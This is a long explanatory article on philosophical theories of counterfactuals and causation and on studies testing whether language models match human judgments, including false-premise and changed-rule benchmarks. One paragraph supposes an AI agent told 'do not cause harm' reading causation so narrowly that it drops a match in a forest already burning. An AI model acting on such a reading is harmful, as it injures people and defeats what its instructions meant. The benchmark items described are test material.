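# Testing whether language models share human counterfactual and causal judgments

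## What counterfactual and causal judgments are, and what sharing them would mean

A counterfactual judgment is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A causal judgment is a claim about whether, or how much, an event caused an outcome. People make both when they explain a delay, assign blame or learn from a mistake, and in many cases they agree closely enough for psychologists to study the pattern. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce these judgments too, and researchers have been testing whether they match people's.

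An example from philosophy shows how the two kinds of judgment differ. Someone goes on holiday. The gardener, whose job is to water the flowers, doesn't water them, and neither does the Queen. The flowers die.

A counterfactual judgment is about what would have happened if something had been different, while a causal judgment is about what caused an outcome. Suppose some flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them. Yet *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) reports that many people name the gardener as a cause of the flowers' death but not the Queen. A language model could therefore agree with people on one kind of judgment and disagree on the other. If it named the Queen as a cause, that would not obviously be a mistake.

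### The closest world

Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, to explain when counterfactuals are true. Their work made counterfactuals respectable among philosophers, who had long distrusted them because they concern things that never happened. The account ranks worlds by how much they resemble the actual one, in what is called a similarity ordering. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in the most similar worlds where A holds. For example, "If the gardener had watered the flowers, they would have lived" is true because in the most similar world where he waters them, the soil and the weather are as they actually were, and the flowers live. In some other worlds he waters them and a freak hailstorm flattens the bed, but those worlds are less similar to the actual one, so they don't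 affect whether the counterfactual is true.

More exactly, Lewis counts the counterfactual as true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C (or, trivially, if A is impossible). Stalnaker assumed a single closest A-world, whereas Lewis allowed ties. For a coin that nobody tossed, Stalnaker's account makes either "it would have landed heads" or "it would not have landed heads" true. On Lewis's account, both are false if the heads-worlds and the tails-worlds tie. A tester who marks one answer to such a question as correct is therefore taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

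None of this settles what counts as similar. Lewis first proposed ordinary overall resemblance, but Kit Fine found a counterexample, which Girard and Triplett (2016) formalise in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*. Suppose President Nixon had a button that launched a nuclear missile. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world where he presses it and a tiny miracle blocks the signal resembles ours far more than a world in ruins does, so ordinary resemblance makes the sentence false. Lewis replied in 1979 with a list of priorities: first avoid large violations of natural law, then maximise the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly, then avoid small violations of law. After that, approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Girard and Triplett instead keep Fine's ordering but consider only worlds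 that agree with ours on whether a miracle occurs, which makes the sentence true.

Lewis's priorities have problems too, as two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) show. Jones always wears his hat when it rains, and on dry days he wears it at random. It is raining, and he has his hat on. "Even if it had not been raining, Jones would have been wearing his hat" sounds false. Now suppose that you decline a bet on heads, and the coin comes up heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" sounds true. Listeners hold the coin's landing fixed but not the hat, although both are particular facts that come after the supposed change. This is probably because the hat depended on the rain, while the coin did not depend on the bet. A bare ranking of worlds does not include this dependence. The linguist Angelika Kratzer complained that the similarity theory "stays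 vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp."

### Causal models and the three steps

A causal model specifies dependence from the start, as a set of variables and equations stating how each variable depends on others. In *Causes and Explanations* (2008), the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, whose definitions much of the later work uses, divide the variables into background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and the rest, whose values the equations determine. Each equation works in only one direction, like an assignment in a programming language. For example, watering determines whether the flowers live, but reviving them some other way would not mean that anyone had watered them.

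For the flower story, let G be 1 if the gardener waters and 0 if he does not, and let Q be the same for the Queen. Let R be 1 if it rains enough to save the flowers; this is the background. Let D be 1 if the flowers die. They die only if all three sources of water fail:

D = (1 − G) × (1 − Q) × (1 − R)

The facts are G = 0, Q = 0 and D = 1. Working out what would have happened if the gardener had watered takes three steps, which Pearl's followers call abduction, action and prediction.

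1. Infer the background. With G and Q both 0, the equation gives D = 1 only if R = 0. It did not rain.
2. Change the variable. Set G to 1, overriding whatever made the gardener neglect his job, and leave everything else alone.
3. Predict. D = 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, so the flowers live.

Setting Q to 1 instead gives the same result, as it should.

The inference step is easy to overlook in this example because it is so simple. In the reverse case, the gardener did water the flowers and they lived, and the question is whether they would have died without him. D is now 0 whether or not it rained, so we can't infer anything about R from the facts. The best available answer is the probability of a dry spell. People who answer "yes, of course" are assuming that it didn't rain.

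Halpern and Pearl note that the procedure also has a closest-world reading. If one equation is replaced with a fixed value and the others are kept, the solution describes the nearest world in which the variable has that value. The model therefore replaces the similarity ordering, but people can still disagree about which variables to include. In Halpern and Pearl's framework a background variable cannot be a cause, so rain cannot be a cause in the flower model above. Similarly, oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire in a model that leaves it out, though one might want to count it as a cause of a fire on Mount Everest. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the three steps define what a counterfactual is within a given model, and that the answers depend strongly on the model's details.

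Even a complete model may not settle a counterfactual question, because people do not always read counterfactuals as interventions. Suppose lighting a cannon produces both a flash and a bang, and nobody has lit it. "If there had been a flash, there would have been a bang" sounds true. But if an intervention produces the flash, as step 2 requires, the cannon stays unlit and there is no bang. Anyone who accepts the sentence has reasoned backwards from the flash to a lit cannon, and from there to the bang, which philosophers call backtracking.

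*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a numerical example in which the two readings can produce different answers. Each of three quantities has its own background term: X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, and Z = X + Y + U₃. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms are 1, 1 and −1. The question is what Z would have been if Y had been 3. On the interventional reading, X stays at 1 and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. On the backtracking reading, the equations still hold, so the extra unit of Y must come from a change in U₁, U₂ or both. If it came from U₂, Z is again 3. If it came from U₁, X would have been 2 and Z is 4. If the two contributed equally, Z is 3.5. The paper cites three psychological studies in which people switched between the readings depending on context. A language model that answers 4 may therefore have understood the equations and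 taken the question in the backtracking sense.

### Causes beyond "but for"

The but-for test is the simplest way to define causes in terms of counterfactuals. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) states it as the rule that A was an actual cause of E if E would not have occurred but for A. Lawyers rely on the test, and it works in most ordinary cases, but it can miss some causes and count too many things as causes.

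Halpern and Pearl use an example of two arsonists to show how it leaves out causes. The arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In one version the forest burns down only if both matches fall, and in the other either match is enough.

| First match | Second match | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropped | dropped | forest burns | forest burns |
| not dropped | dropped | forest survives | forest burns |
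| dropped | not dropped | forest survives | forest burns |
| not dropped | not dropped | forest survives | forest survives |

Both arsonists drop their matches, so the top row describes what happened. The row below shows what would have happened without the first arsonist's match, so comparing the two rows applies the test to him. If the fire needs both matches, removing his saves the forest, and the test counts him as a cause. If either match is enough, the forest burns without his, and likewise without the second arsonist's, so the test counts neither arsonist as a cause. This second case is called overdetermination.

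Halpern and Pearl fix the but-for test by looking for dependence under a contingency. If the second match were absent, the fire would depend on the first, so the first counts as a cause, and by symmetry so does the second. But allowing every contingency would count too many events as causes, as another standard case shows. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would still have shattered, so her throw fails the but-for test, yet hardly anyone doubts that she broke it. Halpern and Pearl hold fixed the actual fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and then remove Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, so her throw was a cause. For Billy, they hold fixed that Suzy's rock did hit. Removing his throw then changes nothing, so it was not a cause.

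The law article *Counterfactual Causation* argues instead that the counterfactual approach never failed in cases with several sufficient causes, and that the potential outcomes framework from statistics resolves the apparent paradox. Lewis thought that symmetrical cases like the arsonists' make poor tests of any theory, because people have no clear judgment about them. This is a bigger problem for test design than for philosophy. A formal definition implies an answer about the arsonists whether or not people agree with it, so only a survey can establish how people judge the case.

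In the flower story, the test admits too many causes, since it counts the Queen and everyone else who could have watered the flowers. People narrow the list, and picking out one of several contributing events as "the" cause is called causal selection. Their choice depends partly on whether an event broke a rule or was unusual, as the gardener's lapse was. Konuk and colleagues (2026) found in *Plural causes* that people can also select several events together as the main cause.

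Philosophers disagree about whether selection leaves out real causes. Lewis holds that the Queen's omission is as much a cause as the gardener's, and that people leave it unmentioned because mentioning it would be pointless. Others hold that a cause must depart from the normal, so the Queen's omission isn't one. If a language model lists the Queen as a cause, its answer is true but pointless on Lewis's view and false on the rival view. Tests can show whether the model selects causes as people do, but not which view is right.

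Counterfactual and causal judgments are thus closely related but can differ. In experiments with colliding balls, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, found a very close quantitative match between people's answers to the two kinds of question. In the flower story, the two judgments do not match. For this reason, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, asked participants for both kinds of judgment about the same situation. The same reason applies when testing a language model.

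Ordinary instructions often depend on causal judgments. Suppose someone tells an AI agent, "do not cause harm." If the agent treats the but-for test as necessary for causation, it will conclude that it does not cause any harm that would have happened anyway, so it may drop a match in a forest that someone else is already setting on fire. If it treats everything that passes the test as a cause, it will count itself as a cause of every harm it could have prevented, and nothing it does could satisfy the instruction. The speaker meant neither of these things. People can follow the instruction without further explanation because they pick out causes in roughly the same way as the speaker.

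### What counts as a wrong answer

Some of these questions have provable answers, so a model's responses can be scored without collecting human judgments. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, built a task entirely from such questions. Each problem supplies example pairs of numbers that follow a rule y = βx + u, where the slope β is the same throughout and the noise u differs from pair to pair. The task is to work out what y would have been in one of those pairs had x been different. If β is 2 and the pair is x = 1, y = 5, then u must be 3, so had x been 4, y would have been 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The researchers trained small networks on this task from scratch, including one with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Given enough examples in the prompt, that network came close to the lowest possible error.

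Miller and colleagues introduce the topic with a man named John who caught the flu at a gathering and is now in bed. If he had stayed away, he would be visiting his grandmother for cake. Most readers will accept this, but there is no proof of it, because John might have caught the flu on the bus instead. We can only judge such a sentence by what people say about it, and the same is true of the judgments about the gardener and the Queen.

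A question can also look mathematical and still have no provable answer. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares people's and language models' probability judgments on problems that specify which things influence which, but not how strong each influence is or how common each thing is to begin with. No single number is correct, so the study measures how well the language models' judgments correlate with people's and, separately, whether a small causal model can reproduce the language models' judgments. The second measure captures coherence, which a respondent could have without resembling a human.

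A model that fails on a question with a provable answer has shown incompetence, but where human judgment is the only standard, diverging from it may or may not be a defect. Readers can therefore learn little about either kind of question from a single score that pools both.

Models can also share a human judgment that is provably unjustified. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to establish that a potential cause has any effect. Every model in the study inferred a causal link anyway. People are prone to the same error, called the illusion of causality, so a model becomes less human-like on this task as it becomes more accurate. The paper takes the result as support for the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding it. That conclusion seems hasty, because people make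 the same error even though they have some grasp of causation.

### Three senses of sharing a judgment

If a language model names the gardener, it shares the human judgment at least in the sense of giving the same answer. It might also share people's sensitivity, so that its answer changes when, and only when, theirs does. And it might reach the answer by the same process. Published claims that models "reason like humans" can mean any of these, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

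A model can give the same answers as people without being sensitive to the same facts. A program that always names the first person in the story would correctly pick the gardener, and it would be right about every similar story that introduces the negligent person first. But if the story were changed so that the gardener was never hired and the Queen had promised to do the watering, people would presumably switch to the Queen, while the program would still name the gardener.

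Gerstenberg and colleagues tested this contrast experimentally. They showed people pairs of collisions that were identical in what actually happened but differed in what would have happened if one ball had been absent. People's causal judgments differed dramatically within a pair. A system that considers only what actually happened must give the same answer for both collisions, so it can agree with people about one of them without taking into account the counterfactual difference that changes their judgments.

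The same sensitivity also doesn't establish the same process. In stories like Suzy and Billy's, one listener might imagine the scene without each throw in turn, while holding fixed whether the other rock actually hit the bottle. Another might apply the rule that whichever rock reaches the bottle first is the cause. The two listeners will give the same answer even if the speed, order or distance of the throws changes, as long as one rock gets there before the other. Written stories make such shortcuts easier. Gerstenberg (2024) points out in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that the stories psychologists use often state outright what would have happened otherwise. A reader can take this from the text, whereas someone watching two balls collide has to work it out.

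Psychologists face the same difficulty with human subjects. Rehder and colleagues' new theory of how people make both kinds of judgment performed as well as the leading theories. Unlike them, it also specified the mental steps people use to compute the answers. If theories that differ on this point can fit human data equally well, then a language model's close match to the same data doesn't show which steps the model uses.

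How people make these judgments is only partly understood. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people have causal mental models (internal representations of how things influence one another) and use them to predict the effects of interventions, including ones they have never seen tried. When a problem exceeds their mental resources, they approximate, which causes some of their errors. A language model that shares this process should therefore be able to predict the effects of unfamiliar interventions, which memorised rules don't cover, and should make mistakes where people do.

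## Testing whether a model can reason from a false premise

To judge whether the flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, a model first has to suppose that he did. The simplest tests of counterfactual judgment check this step by giving the model a false premise and comparing its continuation with the premise and the facts. For example, if the premise is that cats are vegetarians, a continuation that fits it would have families feeding them cabbages rather than fish.

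### Cats that eat cabbages

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) ran an influential early version of this test in *Counterfactual reasoning: Testing language models' understanding of hypothetical scenarios*. They tested five models, all from 2022 or earlier: GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet. They used 32 short stories from a psychology experiment on reading and generated another 10,720 items from templates. Some of the generated items are odd, such as "If cats were greens".

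A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Instead of having the models write answers, the researchers compared the probabilities of "fish" and "cabbages" and counted the items in which "cabbages" was more probable. The table gives GPT-3's results on the generated items, with one example of each type.

| What comes before "feed cats/pets with" | Word that fits | Items where GPT-3 favoured "cabbages" |
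|---|---|---|
| nothing (cats) | fish | 14.7% |
| Because cats are carnivores … | fish | 2.5% |
| If cats were vegetarians … | cabbages | 71.3% |
| If cats were vegetarians … In reality, | fish | 28.0% |
| nothing (pets) | either | 26.2% |
| Because the pets are vegetarians … In fact, | cabbages | 67.8% |
| If the pets were vegetarians … In fact, | fish | 52.4% |

The first three rows make up the basic test, and GPT-3 did well on it. After the false premise, the other four models favoured the word that fitted it in 34% to 67% of the generated items, where guessing would give 50%. On the 32 original stories, GPT-3 got 22 right and GPT-2 got 17, where guessing would give 16.

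But a model can pass this test without supposing that the premise is true. "Vegetarians" and "cabbages" tend to occur together in text, so the model could make vegetable words more probable whenever "vegetarians" is nearby. The real-world control does not rule this out, because it contains "carnivores" instead of "vegetarians".

Li and colleagues therefore added "In reality," after the premise, which makes "fish" correct but keeps the cue word "vegetarians". On the generated items, GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell from 71.3% to 28.0%, so it was not relying on the cue word alone. The other models changed much less. MPNet, the second best of the five, went from 66.9% to 58.1%. On the original stories, GPT-3's preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

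The last three rows of the table replace cats with unspecified pets, so that knowledge about cats can't help. "Because the pets are vegetarians" states that they are, while "If the pets were vegetarians" suggests that they aren't. GPT-3 distinguished the two by about 15 points. But it favoured "cabbages" in only 26.2% of items with no context, and a sentence implying that the pets are not vegetarians doubled that figure, so the word "vegetarians" had more influence than what the sentence implied.

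A follow-up on GPT-3 supports the same conclusion. In items about a pet that loves vegetables, adding "rather than meat" made "fish" more probable whether the sentence began with "If" or "Because", and the difference between the two versions shrank from 7.5 points to 1.5. When the researchers moved "meat" nearer the start of the sentence, the difference reversed, and GPT-3 favoured "fish" more often in the "Because" version, where the pet really did love vegetables.

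### What the human readers did

The original stories come from *Anomalies in Real and Counterfactual Worlds* (Ferguson and Sanford, 2008), which tracked the eye movements of 36 students in each of three experiments. In the first, some readers saw "If cats were vegetarians they would be cheaper for owners to look after", followed by a sentence about families giving their cat a bowl of carrots. On first reading, they spent an average of 328 milliseconds looking at "carrots and". After an ordinary sentence about hungry cats, the averages were 327 milliseconds for carrots and 296 for fish. So the premise had not made carrots easier to read at this stage.

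The premise helped a moment later. While reading the rest of the sentence, readers looked back at earlier text 32% of the time if the carrots had appeared without the premise, but only 9% of the time if they had appeared with it, compared with 12% for fish in the ordinary story. Ferguson and Sanford conclude that people told to imagine a different world still briefly check a statement against the real one before accepting it.

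Their second experiment also addressed the cue-word problem, 15 years before Li and colleagues' paper. The real-world story now began "Evolution dictates that cats are carnivores and cows are vegetarians", so both versions contained "vegetarians". Readers still had early difficulty with "carrots", but this time they looked back at earlier text rather than reading more slowly the first time through.

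These experiments measured how hard a given word was to read, and when. Participants did not choose between carrots and fish, so there is no human percentage to compare with GPT-3's 71.3%. Whether people appear to "accept the premise" also depends on when their reading is measured, because the same reader has difficulty with the word "carrots" at first but not later.

Asking people to continue the text would come closer to what Li and colleagues measured in models. *Understanding Counterfactuality*, a review of the experimental evidence, describes a study in which Ferguson and Cane did this and also recorded brain activity. When a story moved from a counterfactual back to the facts, as in the "In reality" items, the recordings showed no reaction to words that didn't fit. Yet participants produced fitting continuations when they had enough time.

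People also differ in how they respond to counterfactuals. In *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019) played sentences such as "if there had been oranges then there would have been pears" to people looking at pictures. Some people looked at both the picture of the fruit and the picture with neither fruit, which matched the presumed facts, while others looked only at the picture of the fruit.

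### Overriding one fact and keeping another

The example of the vegetarian cats requires little stored knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses a harder kind of question, such as "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" To answer "Italy", a model has to override its stored knowledge that Paris is in France while still using its stored knowledge that the tower is in Paris. This is a two-hop question, because the answer requires two linked facts.

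The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking on yes/no questions about causes, built from similar links. Guessing would score 50%. The accuracies below are for the models without extra training on the task.

| Premise | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known: excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| New: excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
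| Contradictory: excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% |
| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and near 100% for GPT-5 |

Yamin and colleagues interpret the third row as evidence that models struggle to override what they know. They may be right, but the cactus question is a poor test of this. Someone could accept that rain spreads deserts and still think that too much rain rots a cactus, because the two claims are compatible. The models also had to judge whether one event "logically" causes the other, which encourages a strict reading. The expected answers come from chains of events that a language model generated. The study has no human answers to compare them with, so it can't show how much of the error is due to the models and how much to the questions.

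The team's experiments on small networks are more informative, because every correct answer follows from an artificial set of facts. They trained the networks on those facts and then fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on a narrower set of examples. These examples were counterfactual questions of three types, in equal numbers:

- The premise changes the first link. If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
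- The premise changes the second link, as in the Eiffel Tower question.
- The premise is irrelevant. If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?

The networks first learned to repeat whatever the premise had just named. This gives the right answer to every question of the Eiffel Tower type, so the networks would have passed a test made up only of those. When the premise is irrelevant, the same strategy wrongly puts the tower in Canada, and the networks never became good at these questions. They did learn the task when the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, and accuracy then approached 100% even on the hardest type.

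Other work finds that false premises also interfere with plain logic. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar et al., 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on arguments whose conclusions were either true or false in the real world, with instructions to reason only from the premises. The models averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusion was true and 58% when it was false. On one simple form of argument (A or B; not A; therefore B), the gap exceeded 30 points. Prompting the models to first say whether the conclusion was believable halved the average gap to 7 points.

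People also make the mistake of judging an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A model with no such bias would reason more logically than most people, but it would be less humanlike on this measure.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make these errors because they fall back on remembered facts. It tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 Wikipedia introductions with 12 questions about each, and on ten copies of every text with invented names, dates and numbers. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed, by up to 15.7 points on one type of question. Their wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones, so unfamiliar material seems to make reasoning harder in itself. However, an invented company doesn't contradict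 anything a model knows, so the result doesn't show how models reason from a premise that does, such as one that changes where Paris is.

### Long what-if questions

By 2026, leading models did very well on short questions with false premises. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on IfQA, an earlier set of these questions. All six scored between about 90% and 93%.

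Wang and colleagues' own test, WhatIfBench, is harder. They collected its 220 open-ended questions from sites such as Quora and the *xkcd* "What If?" series. One question is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers use another model, GPT-5.4, to score the explanations.

The judge divides an answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever the answer presents one claim as leading to another. The first part of the score is the percentage of those arrows that the answer's wording clearly supports. This rewards explicit reasoning, so even a false causal claim can get credit if it is stated explicitly. For the second part, the judge grades the answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average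 of the two parts.

GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1, and the lowest of the six models scored 52.0. The judge was from the same model family as GPT-5.5 and might have favoured it, so the researchers repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge and got the same ranking.

These scores can't show whether the models reason worse than people, because there is no human baseline (human answers to compare with a model's). Human raters only checked the scoring. Their final scores correlated at 0.83 with the automatic judge's scores and at 0.94 with each other, which supports the judge's scoring.

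Wang and colleagues examined the answers that scored below 60 and found that every model's most common fault was asserting a consequence without the steps leading to it. This causal gap appeared in 49% of the weak answers from GPT-5.5, the best model, and in 60% to 70% of those from the others. Drifting away from the premise was less common, at 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% for the others.

### When the evidence is surprising

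A premise can also be easy to accept but have consequences that most people would guess wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models what would have happened without each of 40 real policies. In one case, Israeli daycare centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and lateness went up, so without the fines it would have been lower.

GPT-5.2 answered 96.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 67.6%. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine answered 63% to 65% correctly. The correct answers come from published research, so the test measures accuracy rather than agreement with people. A model that shared these three people's intuitions would have scored lower than GPT-5.2.

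The main finding in He's paper is that chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, helped less when the evidence didn't match intuition. On questions about the direction of an effect, it raised accuracy by 26.7 points when the evidence matched intuition, but by only 13.8 when it didn't. He concludes that first intuitions continue to steer the written reasoning.

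Another possible explanation is that models misread the questions, which ask what would have happened *without* the policy. A model that instead reports what the policy did will get the direction backwards. Writing out the steps would correct this mistake and lead the model to the right answer on obvious cases. On a counter-intuitive case, a model that wrongly believes fines reduce lateness would answer "decrease" if it misread the question, which happens to be correct. If it read the question carefully, it would answer "increase" and be wrong. Averaged over all the prompts, accuracy on these questions was almost the same for obvious cases (68.2%) and counter-intuitive ones (69%).

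The yes/no questions have a simpler flaw. The correct answer to all 14 is "no", so a program that always answers "no" would score 100%, compared with the models' 98.7%.

### Building an item

Writers of false-premise items need to check how firmly the model knows the fact that the premise denies. Without any context, RoBERTa favoured the word that fits the false premise, such as "cabbages", in 47% of Li and colleagues' generated items. It had little knowledge to override, so its choice of "cabbages" after the premise is weak evidence that it can override what it knows. Writers can address this by first asking the question without the premise and setting aside items where the model has no clear preference.

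Li and colleagues also report that models handled a counterfactual better when they knew the underlying fact better, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.91. But they describe both measures as the difference between the log-probabilities of the counterfactual word and the real-world word, once without context and once after the premise. If they subtracted in the same order both times, a positive correlation means only that words that are probable without context stay probable after the premise, which would count against their conclusion.

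To control for word cues, a test needs items in which the same cue is present but the other answer is correct, as in the "In reality" items. Giving credit only when a model gets both versions of an item right also helps. On the original stories, GPT-3 got both the false-premise and real-world versions right for 50% of the items, where guessing would give 25%. Adding irrelevant premises helps identify models that copy the last thing they read. *CRiT-QA* (2026) replaces the whole chain of facts behind a question but keeps the question the same, so that a model can't succeed by adjusting a single link.

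The hardest choice is how much of the world to hold fixed. Some things must stay the same: Ferguson and Sanford point out that readers of a story in which a peanut falls in love still expect there to be someone it loves and some of the laws of physics to apply. But it is rarely clear from a premise where the changes stop. Under Yamin and colleagues' design, Spanish is the correct answer to the question about a Spanish Paris. However, a model that answers "French" may have accepted the premise and imagined a history like that of South Tyrol, which has belonged to Italy for about a century and where most people still speak German. The tester can state what stays the same or find out what people assume, which a later section covers.

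A model that can't accept a false premise can't make human-like counterfactual judgments, because it is still describing the actual world. But accepting the premise isn't enough. Jones, in the earlier example, always wears his hat in the rain and wears it at random on dry days. If a model is asked whether he would have been wearing his hat if it had not been raining, it could accept that the day was dry and still say yes just because he was in fact wearing it, which most people would not do.

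## Testing familiar tasks under changed rules

Whether Jones would have worn his hat on a dry day is a matter of judgment, but in arithmetic the consequences of a false premise are fixed. For example, if people counted in base nine instead of base ten, every sum would still have a provable answer.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tests on this principle. Each is a counterfactual-world task, meaning a familiar task posed under changed rules. The researchers took tasks that language models already did fairly well, changed a rule, and measured how far accuracy fell. A large fall would suggest that the model had learned a procedure that works only under the usual rules.

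### One sum in two bases

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w, which they call a world. For addition, x is a pair of numbers, y is their sum, and w includes the number base. The default world is the one most examples in ordinary text assume, which is base 10 for addition. The changed version of the task keeps f and replaces w. If the two versions are equally hard, a model with a general procedure for f should do about equally well on both.

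The sum 27 + 35 is valid in base 10 and in base 9, which has no digit 9.

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits | 7 + 5 is twelve | 7 + 5 is twelve |
| Take out one full group | one ten, 2 left over | one nine, 3 left over |
| Write and carry | write 2, carry 1 | write 3, carry 1 |
| Add the left-hand digits | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| Answer | 62 | 63 |

Converting to base 10 confirms the base-9 answer. The two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 3 × 9 + 5 = 32, and their sum is 57, which is 6 × 9 + 3.

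For the changed bases, Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the instruction would get them all wrong. But a model that gives the base-10 answer, 62, might not have understood "base-9", or it might have understood and still added in base 10. To tell which, they added a comprehension check, a much simpler question that also depends on the changed rule. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30.

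GPT-4 passed 90% of the base-9 checks but got only 38.6% of the base-9 sums right, even when prompted to think step by step. It had apparently learned the rule but often failed to apply it.

But a model that ignored the instruction could score 50% on the check, because half of its questions were about numbers ending in 0, and the number after 30 is 31 in either base. GPT-4 must have got at least 80% of the other half right, which is still a good result. Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, about what they would have scored by ignoring the instruction, so their wrong answers to base-9 sums may show only that they didn't understand the rule.

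### How far accuracy fell

The four models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM-2, all from 2023. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting on seven of the tasks.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict a program's output | positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
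| Say whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | one matching rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Name a note in a famous melody | a different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | a non-English word order | 76.0% | 66% to 70% | 95% to 100% |

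GPT-4 also did worse on the other four tasks: writing programs, locating objects when the compass directions change, drawing objects upside down or sideways, and fingering chords on a retuned guitar or ukulele. The chess result is especially poor. GPT-4 always identified the new starting positions of the knights and bishops, but it judged whether openings were legal under those positions with little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

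The other models' accuracy on addition fell further. GPT-3.5 went from 99.0% in base 10 to 9.8% in base 9, Claude from 98.7% to 0.9%, and PaLM-2 from 82.2% to 0.6%.

Accuracy also depended on how common the rule was. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are both common in computing, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which are closer to base 10. PaLM-2 did better under one changed rule than under the default, locating objects correctly 95% of the time when north and south were swapped, compared with 84% under the usual directions. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some plotting software already uses the swapped arrangement.

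Some of the changed tasks may be harder. A musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key might recall the tune in its normal key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Sums in base 9 also have slightly more digits on average, although this can hardly explain a fall of 60 points.

### Reasoning and reciting together

Despite these falls, on most tasks the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the changed ones. The same held within tasks, where the guitar chords that GPT-4 handled better in standard tuning were also the ones it handled better in altered tunings. Wu and colleagues conclude that some of the models' skill transfers, and that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

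When the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues argue that the smaller drop in base 10 is further evidence that the model recites memorised answers, since a memorised answer is no harder to produce when the sum is longer.

But GPT-4 could produce this pattern without memorising any sums. Suppose it handles each column of a base-9 sum correctly 62% of the time. It would then get 0.62² = 38% of two-digit sums and 0.62⁴ = 15% of four-digit sums right, almost exactly its measured scores. The fit is worse for three-digit sums, where the predicted score is 24% and GPT-4 scored 32.2%. With 99% accuracy per column, the decline would be very small. The slower decline in base 10 may therefore mean only that GPT-4 was more reliable at each step, perhaps because the usual procedure was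 so common in its training data.

GPT-4 also improved a great deal when the prompt included worked examples. With 16 examples, it scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10, so the gap shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the improvement was levelling off before the gap closed. But a model that reaches 88% after 16 examples must already have had most of the skill, so its base 9 score of 38.6% without examples understated what it could do.

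### The letter-string dispute

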